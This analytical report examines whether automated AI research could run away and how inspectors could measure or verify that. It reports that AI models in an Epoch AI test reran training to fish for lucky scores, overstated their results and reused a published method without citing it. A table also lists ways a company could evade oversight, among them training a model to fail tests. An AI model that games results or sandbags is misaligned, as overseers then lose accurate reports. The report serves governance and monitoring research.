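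Suppose that λ is 1 and β is 0.8, so r is 1.25 and the exponent λ−β is +0.2. Each doubling of A multiplies the growth rate by 2^0.2, or about 1.15, so the next doubling takes about 13% less time. If the first takes 6 months, the second takes 5.2 and the third 4.5. Infinitely many doublings would take only 6 ÷ (1 − 0.87), or about 46 months, in total. If β is 1.2 instead, r is 0.83 and the exponent is −0.2. Each doubling then takes about 15% longer than the one before, so the first three take 6, 6.9 and 7.9 months.

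Taken literally, the first case means that software becomes infinitely good in under four years. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, doubts that anyone in the field believes this, and explains that a minimum generation time, the time an AI needs to build its successor, would prevent it. Only a limited number of generations would then fit into 46 months, so software quality would stay finite. Progress could still accelerate for a while. Ord finds it plausible that progress would speed up from a human pace to a machine pace, hold steady there, and then slow as software approached some limit.

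### What is r?

Researchers can estimate r without knowing λ or β separately. When software improves at a steady rate, growing effort exactly offsets growing difficulty, so r equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli estimates that AI's efficiency has grown about 2.5-fold a year and that the staff of leading laboratories has grown about 2.4-fold a year. The natural logarithms of these figures are about 0.92 and 0.86, and dividing them gives an r of 1.07.

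Other researchers have used different data. Eth and Davidson argued in *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that the feedback could overcome diminishing returns. Davidson and Houlden built a fuller model of the same process in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?* (2025). Ho and Whitfill, of the research group Epoch AI, compared several areas of AI in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (2025). The lowest estimate comes from Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho's work on computer chess in *Estimating Idea Production* (2024). Tadepalli collects most of these figures.

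| Source | Area | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdil, Besiroglu and Ho | Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |
| Tadepalli | AI efficiency, mainly in running models | 1.07 | 0.45–2.52 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4–3.6 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Eth and Davidson | AI software | None given | 1–4 |

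Most central estimates are above 1, but most of the ranges extend well below it. The chess estimate matches the fading example above, and the computer vision estimates are close to the accelerating one. Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) reviewed the earlier evidence and judged it inconclusive because the estimates above 1 were not statistically significant.

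The estimate for language models looks the most alarming, but it measures research effort by counting published papers. Ho and Whitfill point out that this misses ideas from neighbouring fields, such as the residual connections that language models took from computer vision. They also tried a method based on OpenAI's staff and computing power, and their figures for it give an r of about 0.96. Cunningham and colleagues assume that software and research effort each triple in a year, which makes r exactly 1. These two estimates and Tadepalli's 1.07 are all based on what companies put into research, and all are very close to the border.

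These estimates may be wrong in either direction. Tadepalli counts only staff as research effort, although the companies' computing power was also growing fast. Some of the progress credited to researchers may be due to chips, in which case r is lower. But academic research has probably grown more slowly than research at companies, so including it would raise r. The model may also fail, because economists have tested it on growth of a few per cent a year, and an intelligence explosion would be far outside that range.

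In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) work out what the higher estimates would mean. The co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. Averaging Ho and Whitfill's results gives an exponent of 0.39, so each doubling takes 76% as long as the one before. Starting from a doubling time of 4.5 months, progress would be ten times as fast after about 17 months, and a year of progress at today's pace would take about five weeks. This assumes full automation, an r that stays high, and no other bottlenecks.

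### Would computing power hold it back?

The most likely bottleneck is computing power for experiments. Without more of it, even a million AI researchers may not speed up progress much, because they may have many more ideas than they can test.

Ho and Whitfill estimate that computing power accounts for about two-thirds of the research input at a leading company, and labour for the rest. If better software multiplies the AI researchers but not the chips, only a third of the input grows, which divides r by three. Even their highest estimate falls from 1.89 to 0.63. On this assumption, no central estimate in the table would support a runaway.

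A stricter version of the argument puts a ceiling on the pace of progress. Davidson, in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, shows that under one common economic formula, an unlimited supply of superintelligent researchers would speed up software progress only about 30-fold. That ceiling would rule out endless acceleration, but a single year could still be very dangerous, because ten years of progress at today's pace would take four months.

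One reply to the bottleneck argument is that the ratio of researchers to computing power has already changed enormously without either becoming a hard limit. Better researchers can also design experiments more carefully or learn more from small ones. In *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, Whitfill and Wu (2025) tested whether labour can replace computing power, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. In their baseline model, it can do so fairly easily. In a second model, which accounts for the growing size of the most advanced AI systems, the two are complements, so each is of limited use without the other.

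The disagreement therefore depends on whether useful experiments have to grow along with the largest models. If they do, efficient software doesn't solve the problem, because it reduces the computing power each experiment needs but also allows larger models, which need larger experiments. If small experiments reliably predict what will work at full size, the bottleneck is much weaker. Chan and colleagues say researchers need more data to settle this. Ho and Whitfill suggest giving researchers randomly chosen computing budgets and comparing their results, which would provide better evidence than more arguments about old data. However, only a few companies could afford to run such tests at the scale of the most advanced models.

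### Time, stubborn tasks and data

Training also takes time. Chan and colleagues put the longest training runs at three months or more, and adding researchers does not automatically shorten them. Developers can partly avoid the delay by repeatedly improving one model after its main training, though nobody knows how much a model can improve this way.

Some tasks may resist automation. The simple model treats many poor researchers as equal to one excellent researcher. Tadepalli objects that no number of first-year computer science students could match Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. In Tadepalli's own model, a runaway therefore requires AI to become more efficient at the tasks it can already do and to take over the remaining tasks fast enough. Each requirement has its own version of r, which must be above 1. Tadepalli's central estimates are 1.07 for efficiency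 and 3.45 for taking over tasks, so efficiency is the more likely obstacle.

Tadepalli then ran the model 200,000 times with inputs drawn from the range of published evidence, and progress ran away in 49% of the runs. He warns against reporting this as a 49% chance of an intelligence explosion, because the result depends on how he chose the ranges. The model also leaves out limits on computing power for training and experiments. The more useful result is that uncertainty about how fast efficiency is improving accounts for 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than all other inputs combined.

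A shortage of data may be another obstacle. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won't prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) concludes that it would slow acceleration but not stop it, because AI researchers could first invent methods that learn from less data. Tom Reed, a former researcher at the think tank GovAI, answers this well in Transformer's *A data bottleneck could slow the superintelligence race*. He argues that AI needs data to become a good researcher in the first place, and that it may learn skills such as designing experiments only through real experience. The new methods might therefore come too late to remove the shortage, because the shortage itself delays them.

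### The reproduction number

*Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) adapts the reproduction number from the study of epidemics. A disease spreads if each case causes more than one new case, and dies out if it causes fewer. The AI version compares how much a gain in AI's research ability helps later research with how much harder the next gain becomes. It counts only the help that survives testing, training and deployment. If the number is above 1, small gains grow from one cycle of development to the next, and if it is below 1, they shrink. In the simple growth model, the reproduction number equals r if all the help survives.

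Burtsev's version of the number can change over time. It rises as AI becomes more capable, because AI's contributions then get through more easily. Later, it falls as researchers use up what current methods can achieve and progress gets much harder. Burtsev simulated four strengths of feedback and compared them with a world without feedback. The table shows how many years each takes to reach artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning broad competence across many kinds of task, and then superintelligence.

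| Scenario | Strength of feedback | Years to AGI | Years to superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No feedback | 0 | 24.00 | 96.00 |
| Smooth scaling | 0.5 | 21.35 | 74.13 |
| Weak supercriticality | 3 | 12.90 | 24.73 |
| Transient takeoff | 6 | 8.40 | 11.08 |
| Rapid transition | 15 | 4.50 | 4.95 |

Burtsev took the 24 years from surveys in which experts expected AGI around 2050, and chose the feedback strengths to illustrate different kinds of behaviour. The dates are therefore not forecasts, and the comparisons between rows are more informative.

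In the smooth scaling scenario, the reproduction number never reaches 1, so the feedback never sustains itself, but it still brings AGI forward by about 2.7 years and superintelligence by about 22 years. A red line set at a reproduction number of 1 would permit this speedup. Ord similarly argues that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, the world would get a decade of progress every year.

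The weak supercriticality scenario poses a different problem because the line is crossed in both directions without any obvious sign. The reproduction number rises a little above 1 and falls back well before AGI arrives, yet AGI comes in about half the time it would take with no feedback. Burtsev explains that the growth rate of small gains starts from zero at a reproduction number of 1, so the growth looks like ordinary progress at first. With his starting values and a reproduction number of 1.1, his formula shows a small extra gain growing by less than 1% a year.

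A red line applied to each company separately could miss the point at which improvement becomes self-sustaining. Burtsev models three research groups that are each below 1, the threshold for self-sustaining improvement, but learn so much from one another that the network as a whole is above it. Inspectors could visit all three and correctly report that none had crossed the threshold.

### Recognising the crossing

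Suppose governments agreed to act when AI research began to compound. Inspectors would then have to tell apart two laboratories that follow the growth model's two examples, with exponents of +0.2 and −0.2. Both laboratories' software becomes twice as good in the first 6 months. After a year, the accelerating laboratory's software is about 4.5 times as good as at the start, and the fading one's is about 3.7 times as good. After three years, the multiples are about 1,800 and 24. The first-year gap is smaller than the disagreement over how fast software is improving now. Cunningham and colleagues cite one estimate of 3.5-fold a year for the whole process of building models and another of tenfold.

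A stronger feedback loop would be easier to detect but would leave less time to respond. In the growth model, whenever r is above 1, the doubling time shrinks in proportion to the time left before the model's curve goes to infinity, so when the doubling time has halved, half of the initial time left has passed. That happens after about 23 months in the example with an exponent of +0.2, and after less than 10 months with Chan and colleagues' figures. Real limits would slow growth before it reached that point, but inspectors who wait for unmistakable acceleration will use up much of their warning time.

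They could also raise a false alarm, because a temporary spurt could look just like the start of a runaway. Cunningham and colleagues describe "growth spurts", in which AI rapidly improves one part of the process until there is little left to improve. If two necessary steps each use half the computing power and AI cuts one step's use to almost nothing, overall efficiency doubles and then stops improving until the other step gets better.

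Ord concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve. An estimate of r above 1 is still evidence for one, but the available measurements are too rough to be conclusive when r is close to 1. A measured speed-up, such as the one METR studied at Anthropic, isn't conclusive either, because a company can make fast progress with feedback too weak to sustain itself. If r is close to 1, as the estimates from company data suggest, governments would probably not recognise that r had passed 1 until afterwards.

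Inspectors might do better to measure the feedback directly. Cunningham and colleagues try this using the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. They estimate that a 1% gain in software efficiency adds about 0.065 points to the index. For the feedback to sustain itself, those 0.065 points must make research about 1% more productive, so a full point must make it at least 15% more productive. They roughly estimate that, since coding agents arrived, a full point has made research 9% more productive, which is below the threshold but rising. A better estimate would require companies to disclose how they divide their research spending between staff, experiments and running AI researchers. Cunningham and colleagues found no public data on spending to run AI researchers.

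## How well can the speed-up inside a company be measured?

A limit on the pace of AI progress can work only as well as that pace can be measured. The most thorough measurement so far comes from staff of the evaluator METR, who worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They concluded on 5 November that Anthropic was probably improving its models about twice as fast as before, though they would not be surprised if the true multiple were closer to 1.3 or 3.

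### Eleven weeks inside Anthropic

Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) puts the team at about two and a half full-time people, so the whole job took about six person-months of labour. The team interviewed about fifteen employees and studied internal data on test scores, training compute, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic also showed them measurements from different stages of training and forecasts for a future model. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) quotes METR calling this access "unprecedented". However, METR could not freely use Anthropic's internal systems or its unreleased models (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

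METR's main public evidence is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many AI tests into one score. Since October 2025, the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8.

The index mostly covers well-specified tasks, and METR is unsure how closely it tracks ability at messier work. Some news coverage left out this qualification. For example, Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its AI systems around twice as quickly as a year earlier.

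Readers cannot check most of the other evidence. METR was free to publish its main conclusions, but Anthropic redacted "a majority of the evidence we found most informative", saying it could help other developers speed up. The missing material includes estimates of algorithmic progress and details of bottlenecks, which researchers need to work out whether AI research is starting to compound. Lorica reports that METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year, but outsiders cannot verify that finding.

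METR took no payment, though Anthropic gave it free use of its models. One team member declined a job offer from Anthropic, and METR had a colleague without that conflict review the person's work.

### Has the pace doubled?

Suppose a treaty drew its red line at twice the earlier pace. METR's 95% interval runs from 1.5 to 2.8 times that pace, so inspectors could only give a probability that Anthropic had crossed the line. Assume the error follows a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, where halving and doubling are steps of equal size. A 95% interval is 3.92 standard deviations wide, so one standard deviation is (ln 2.8 − ln 1.5) ÷ 3.92, or about 0.16. A curve centred on 1.9 gives a 37% chance that the true figure is above 2. But METR's interval extends further above 1.9 than below it, and a curve centred on its logarithmic midpoint, 2.05, gives a 56% chance. Whether Anthropic had probably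 crossed the line therefore depends on where the curve is centred.

In November, Anthropic stated in its share-sale filing that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold, which is also set at twice an earlier pace. Days later, in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) concluded from METR's public findings that Anthropic had already crossed it. Cotra works at METR but took no part in the assessment.

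Police often allow for error in speed cameras by fining only drivers who are clearly over the limit. Inspectors of AI companies would need a large allowance. With errors of this size, they could be 95% sure that a company had passed twice the earlier pace only once they measured about 2.6 times that pace. In the growth model's accelerating example, where r is 1.25, software would become almost four times as good while the pace rose from 2 to 2.6 times. A line at five times the earlier pace would have caused no dispute in 2026, since even the top of METR's interval is far below it. But once a company reached that line, governments might have little time to act.

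These probabilities also depend on METR having analysed the data in the right way. Other reasonable choices gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9, and including models from all developers gave 1.4. Bot Mutiny reports that METR offers two possible explanations for the lower figure. Anthropic's earlier figures may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to the tests than other companies' models.

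The estimate also depends on which Anthropic models are included. Mowshowitz reports that adding recent internal models raised an earlier estimate from about 1.7 to about 1.9. The internal models make it hard to believe that progress jumped once, when Anthropic introduced its larger Mythos models, and otherwise continued at the old rate. Someone who saw only the public models could still argue this. Even with the internal models, a smaller change of pace is possible. *dprkay's Shortform* (dprkay, 2026) redrew METR's graph with both a jump at Mythos and a steeper trend afterwards, and found that a trend 1.63 times as steep as the old one matched the data quite well. A forum user's graph can't replace METR's analysis, but a company facing a penalty would hire statisticians to do the same thing. A treaty would therefore have to fix the models, the dates and the shape of the curve before anyone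 had seen the data.

Such an estimate is also out of date by the time it comes out. METR's figure is an average over the year since October 2025. If the pace rose throughout that year, the figure is closer to the pace in spring 2026 than to the pace in autumn 2026.

### How much of the speed-up is due to AI?

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It guesses AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%, but calls this judgement substantially uncertain. It thinks other factors probably contributed in late 2025, when the acceleration began.

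*Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead et al., 2026) calculates that METR's figures imply AI has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. On a logarithmic scale, 80% of a doubling is 2^0.8, or about 1.74. Anthropic could therefore exceed a limit of twice the earlier pace if the limit counted the total speed-up, but stay under it if the limit counted only the part due to AI.

In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist doubts that AI agents caused the change at all. The rate at which OpenAI's scores rose roughly doubled in 2024, around the time the company introduced models trained to reason at length before answering. Anthropic's rate did not change then, but it roughly doubled in late 2025. Nobody credited coding agents with OpenAI's speed-up, because the agents of 2024 were not good enough. Anthropic may have got the same gain from reasoning training a year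 later.

This is plausible, and it fits METR's view that factors other than AI mattered in late 2025. But nostalgebraist worked from public scores, whereas METR had interviews and internal measurements from several stages of training. Anthropic's pace over the next year or so should help show who is right. It should hold steady, as OpenAI's did after 2024, if Anthropic made a single late gain, and keep rising if AI is contributing more and more to the research.

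METR also found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important parts of model training, although researchers described "signs of life". If METR is right about the pace, Anthropic roughly doubled it while people were still deeply involved, so a red line that applied only to research without humans would not have covered any of the acceleration.

Well-informed outsiders underestimated the speed-up. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times this year. A government relying on outside experts would probably have underestimated it too.

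### Counting code, hours and opinions

Companies also publish simpler figures. Anthropic's best-known one is the share of its merged code that Claude writes, which passed 80% in May 2026. This share cannot exceed 100%, so it can rise only a little further, even if Claude goes from writing code on request to running whole projects.

The amount of code has no such ceiling. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's staff merged eight times as much code per person per day as they did in 2021–2024. Anthropic calls this "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because it measures the quantity of code rather than its quality. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the figure is still informative. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all the standard economic models Kwa tried imply that coding agents have more than doubled a researcher's effective output.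 To illustrate, suppose output is the product of code and other work, each raised to the power of its share of the job. If coding is a third of the job, eight times as much code multiplies output by the cube root of eight, which is two. Some of Kwa's colleagues disagree, and the assumption about the new code is a big one, because AI may write fifty lines where a person would have written ten.

Anthropic has also reported larger gains on particular coding tasks. Claude's success rate on the hardest and least clearly specified ones reached 76% in May 2026, up 50 percentage points in six months, according to Tom's Hardware. In another test, each new model tries to make some training code run faster. Claude Opus 4 roughly tripled the code's speed in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. Such tests show what AI can do when a computer can check the result, but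 speeding up one test program 52-fold does not mean the company trains its models 52 times as fast.

The share of research that AI leads comes closer to what a red line is about. Anthropic put it at 26% in September. Mowshowitz cites an extrapolation by the writer Benjamin Todd in which Claude would lead Anthropic's internal research by mid-2027 and plausibly come close to full automation by the end of that year. But the figure depends on how the company weighs its tasks. Suppose a laboratory has 100 research tasks, of which 90 are routine and 10 determine what everybody works on next. If each task counts equally, AI would score 90% by leading all the routine tasks, even though people still made every important decision, and only 10% by leading the tasks that matter.

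OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that by mid-August the company's research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every human workday, up from less than one before June. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* explains that this means 24.8 hours of agent running time per eight-hour human day, with many agents running at once. The ratio does not mean that AI did three times as much research as people, because it counts running time rather than results. An agent that repeats a failed experiment all night adds far more to the total than one that solves the problem in a minute.

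OpenAI's other figures are better evidence of who directs the research. Agents' work on every kind of research activity grew between January and August, but high-level planning remained a minimal part of it. Over the previous six months, people had to intervene at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. The number of experiments per researcher reached a record, but OpenAI's computing power had also grown, so agents may not account for the whole increase. OpenAI warns that progress probably won't keep pace with these measures, because the tasks hardest to automate will take up more and more of researchers' time.

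Companies can also ask their staff how much AI helps. Anthropic reported a fourfold productivity gain based on one such survey. *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive*, an article on Redwood Research's blog, explains that, taken literally, this would mean Anthropic would be equally happy to give up AI if each technical employee could do four hours' work in one. The article considers this very unlikely, and METR's later estimate of a doubling gives the fourfold figure little support. METR (2026) had already criticised an earlier Anthropic survey for its small sample and its framing, and Anthropic for counting one missing answer as a "no".

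### Giving AI a research problem

A different approach is to give AI a research problem and see whether it can solve it. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a test in which Epoch AI asked two models to invent a new training technique. Human researchers had recently published a good one, Self-Distillation Policy Optimization, in which a model learns from its own mistakes, but neither model had seen the paper. Each model had 3,000 hours of processor time for experiments and no internet access. It had to come up with ideas, test them and decide when to stop.

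OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain. A more generous count gives 35%, but Sol's method made training much slower and seems to be copied from earlier techniques. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 produced a technique that brought no improvement. Both models repeated nearly identical training runs until one scored better by chance, and both overstated their results in their write-ups. In its working notes, Fable 5 described the repeats as "purely to fish for better checkpoints". Anyone using such a test to enforce a red line would need experts to check every result.

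Kirgis and colleagues reported a similar failure in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026). Agents worked on two unpublished research questions, and the original authors rejected both results.

Epoch AI's test covers one problem and the other study covers two, so neither is strong evidence about AI research in general. They do suggest that the acceleration METR measured came mostly from AI helping researchers, since the models were still poor researchers by themselves. The results will also go out of date. While Epoch AI was preparing its write-up, newer models appeared that had probably seen the paper during training. GPT-6 Astra scored highest by partly reconstructing the published method, without mentioning its source. Even with that advantage, the newer models did not fully solve the task, so they still had trouble carrying out a good idea as well as coming up with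 one. But the test could no longer show whether they could invent a method themselves. An inspectorate using such tests would need a steady supply of good unpublished research.

### Why the tests are running out

METR's best-known measure of AI ability is the time horizon, the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes in about half of its attempts. By March 2026 the test was close to its limit. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. If time horizons double every four months, as METR's original graph showed, this more than twelvefold range is equivalent to over 14 months of progress.

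The interval was so wide because the test had few very long tasks, and METR had often guessed how long people would take to do them. Measuring those times requires hiring skilled people to do the tasks. A task that takes an expert a month costs a month's pay, and AI may have improved considerably by the time the expert finishes.

METR updated the test on 20 November 2026. The full title of *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) adds that these abilities "are getting harder to measure". METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities continued to improve exponentially on tasks with checkable answers. But when METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the tests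 useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

These results don't measure the range of ability where a red line would need a measurement. Models are reaching the top of the scale on checkable tasks, so a better model can hardly score any higher. They scored zero on designing tests, so a model could improve a great deal before anybody noticed. There is also no answer key for judging whether a test design is useful, so if METR's staff began to approve some of the models' designs, a company could say that the staff had become more generous.

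The companies have the same difficulty. According to Benzinga (2026), Anthropic admitted in August that its most concrete task-based tests had begun to saturate, which made it less confident that AI had not yet doubled the speed of its research. METR also says that Anthropic's tests are increasingly saturated, which weakens the index behind the estimate of 1.9.

High test scores may also be a poor guide to performance on ordinary work. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on tasks from Epoch AI's own work. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee, including the two with the highest scores on its index. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the task lengths predicted from test scores with those OpenAI and Google see in their own work. For tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, the predicted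 lengths are 33 times those seen at OpenAI and 41 times those seen at Google. Part of the difference may come from how the companies define success. Even so, a red line drawn at tasks that take a person a month would be crossed far sooner if measured by test scores than if measured by the companies' own work.

### How a company could stay under the line

Companies that want to sell shares have reasons to publish high figures, but they would have reasons to publish low ones if a high figure meant they had to stop work. There are already signs of what that might look like. Anthropic said publicly in August that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2", the level at which its own policy imposes extra duties. According to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026), METR calculated from the private version of the same report that one leading indicator implied a factor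 of 1.97.

A company that wanted low readings would have many ways to get them without lying or slowing its research.

| Measure | How a company could lower it | What inspectors would need |
|---|---|---|
| Capability index | Leave its best internal models untested, or give them little computing power during tests | A list of every large training run, and the right to test any model themselves |
| AI's share of code | Have employees lightly rewrite AI's code and submit it as their own | The history of each change, matched with the agents' logs |
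| Share of research led by AI | Break up tasks so that an employee gives the AI several small instructions instead of one large one | Complete transcripts for tasks that inspectors pick at random |
| Agent-workdays | Run fewer agents on faster chips, or pay a contractor to run them | Computing records from the company, its affiliates and its contractors |
| Tests of research skill | Submit a weaker model, or train the model to fail | Direct access to the best model, and permission to retrain it to see whether it is holding back |
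| Staff surveys | Remind employees that high answers could halt their work | Confidential interviews with employees whom inspectors choose |

The company's figures for code and agents are the easiest to manipulate, because it can change them by reorganising its paperwork or computers. The capability index is harder to manipulate if inspectors can test every model. The company could still hold its score down by concentrating on skills that the index leaves out, such as choosing good experiments, and those skills may matter most for RSI.

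Computing records are probably the most useful evidence a company could provide. Experiments and agents both need chips, so a company that hides a large project from its records has to explain where the computing power went. The records would have to cover the whole company, because computing power can move between models. After OpenAI restricted its Astra models for security reasons in August, the computing power for research on Astra-class models fell by 59.2% in the following week, but about 85% of what this freed went to other models. A red line that applied only to a company's most advanced model could likewise let research continue almost as before on the next most advanced one.

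METR planned to check how Anthropic divided its computing power between safety research and making models more capable. Bot Mutiny reports that Anthropic dropped the check midway through the assessment, before METR had reached a conclusion. Without this information, inspectors who saw progress slow couldn't tell whether the company had changed its priorities or had only stopped testing its best models.

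Inspectors could also measure AI's contribution with an experiment. They could take agents away from randomly chosen research teams for a month and compare those teams' progress with that of the others. This would show how much the company depended on AI without relying on anyone's count of code or hours. A company might object to losing a month's work, and the teams without agents could deliberately work slowly or work unusually hard. A month is also too short to show whether the research leads to better models. Even with these problems, the experiment would be better evidence than a guess of 80%.

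For any of these measures to be reliable, a company would have to reveal its unreleased models, its training runs and its use of computing power. Anthropic let METR see much of this but kept most of the important parts from the public. That is understandable, because a rival could use the information to catch up, but under an international red line that rival may be the one asking for proof.

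## Could a rival state or an inspector see the crossing?

Automated AI research uses the same buildings, chips and electricity as a chatbot business. A rival government can therefore see that an AI company is busy without knowing whether it is automating research or serving customers. METR's team worked inside Anthropic, with the company's help, and still could not determine precisely how fast Anthropic's models were improving. A foreign intelligence service would start without that access, relying on satellite images, sales records and whatever its spies could steal.

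### What shows from outside

| Sign | Where a rival could look | Does it separate RSI from ordinary business? |
|---|---|---|
| Buildings, cooling plant and power use | Satellite images, electricity records | No. A data centre that serves customers looks the same |
| Chip purchases | Sales records, company accounts | No. A company with more customers also buys more chips |
| Work running on the chips | Sensors and records inside the data centre | Partly. Training a model looks different from running one, but people and AI can both order a training run |
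| Staffing | Job advertisements, employment records | Weakly. A company may stop hiring to save money, or keep researchers it no longer needs |
| Published models | Public tests | Partly, and late. They show the pace of progress but not who did the research |
| Leaks and espionage | Employees, stolen files and messages | Yes, if the source knows how the company does its research |

The most telling sign is probably how much computing power a company uses to run models for its own staff, compared with how much it uses for customers. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) suggests tracking this ratio. Both uses rise as a company grows, so a shift towards internal use is a better sign of automation than growth alone. AI companies probably track these figures closely to control costs, but outsiders can only estimate them roughly from spending.

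*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) lists other useful signs that companies also treat as private: the number of experiments, the ways they fail and the share designed by AI. Chan and colleagues found that mandatory reporting rules either do not adequately cover AI research inside companies or do not specify what to report. Each company currently chooses what to publish, though OpenAI thinks the law should require companies to track their progress towards RSI publicly.

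Some signs are obvious to employees but can't be seen from outside the company. Several OpenAI teams held office hours for researchers whose experiments had gone wrong. Attendance fell in 2026 as coding agents took over the troubleshooting, and one team ended its sessions.

Published models are a less reliable sign of what a company can do if it keeps its best ones to itself. Two researchers interviewed by Field and colleagues named the decision to withhold models as a key milestone on the way to automated research. A rival might notice that a company had stopped releasing models, but the company might just have run into problems. In the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused some training for two weeks to improve security.

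### Ten thousand AI researchers

Suppose a company runs 10,000 AI systems as researchers day and night. The leading AI companies together employed roughly that many people in 2025, according to Epoch AI. How many chips would those systems need?

Epoch AI estimated in October 2025 that OpenAI was using the equivalent of about 480,000 Nvidia H100 chips to run its models. Those chips produced about 19 trillion tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) a day, or about 40 million per chip. On METR's software tasks, a model used 800,000 to 8 million tokens to do what a person does in an eight-hour day. An AI researcher running around the clock would do three such days' work every 24 hours, so 10,000 of them would use 24 to 240 billion tokens a day. That would take 600 to 6,000 chips.

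Agents have since come to use more tokens. By mid-August 2026 the median OpenAI researcher was using more than $600 worth of AI a day at public prices, and the top tenth were each using more than $7,000, so the average was at least $940 (40% × $600 + 10% × $7,000). This paid for about 3.1 agent-workdays per researcher, or about $300 per agent-workday. At $10 per million tokens, the price Epoch AI used for GPT-5, $300 buys 30 million tokens. At that rate of use, 10,000 AI researchers would need about 23,000 chips. This estimate is rough because prices differ between models and include a profit margin.

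Their experiments would need many more chips. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that OpenAI had the equivalent of 1.74 million H100s at the end of 2025 and used about half of them for research and training. Epoch AI has found that final training runs take only a small share of that half. Experiments on OpenAI's scale would therefore take the equivalent of at least 435,000 H100s, and perhaps nearly 870,000.

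A company could make do with fewer. Dean's best guess in *Compute Forecast* (2025) is that a leading company in late 2027 will use 6% of its computing power to run AI researchers and 35% for their experiments, a ratio of about one to six.

| Part of the research | Chips (H100-equivalents) | Share of OpenAI's chips at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Running 10,000 AI researchers, from 2025 token counts | 600–6,000 | 0.03–0.3% |
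| Running them, from OpenAI's 2026 spending | 23,000 | 1.3% |
| Their experiments, at Dean's ratio | 3,500–134,000 | 0.2–8% |
| Their experiments, on OpenAI's 2025 scale | 435,000–870,000 | 25–50% |

A developer could easily hide AI agents doing research inside a large commercial cluster. Even the highest estimate of the chips they would need is less than 3% of those OpenAI used to serve customers, and an agent writing code for the company looks much like one writing code for a customer. The developer could not hide experiments on OpenAI's scale there, because they would fill a quarter to half of the cluster and much of the work would be training.

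But the company wouldn't need to hide its experiments, because human researchers run them too. A rival would see hundreds of thousands of chips running experiments both before and after AI took over the research. AI would now choose the experiments, and the only physical trace of that change would be a few thousand chips doing what looks like ordinary business.

### Can states watch each other well enough?

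The political scientist Jason Ross Arnold thinks rival states cannot see the crossing. His paper *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) criticises MAIM, which requires each state to know when to sabotage the other's AI projects. A state might see a rival stockpiling chips for a national cloud service, mistake this for a bid for superintelligence, and attack. Or it might miss a new kind of model and find out too late.

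Arnold gives four reasons to expect such mistakes:

- Chips and data centres are poor guides to progress, because better algorithms can matter as much. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised senior US officials in January 2025 with a model that had cost far less than its American competitors.
- Progress may come in bursts that are over before analysts have understood them.
- The work is spread over many companies and sites. Arnold counts at least a dozen laboratories in the United States alone.
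- Spying is itself provocative. An agent who steals files to check on a rival's progress can also use them to catch up, and the rival cannot tell which purpose the agent had.

Arnold also expects the United States to see less of China's AI work than China sees of American work. American laboratories have poor security, while a powerful state protects Chinese ones. However, many Chinese companies publish their models for anyone to examine.

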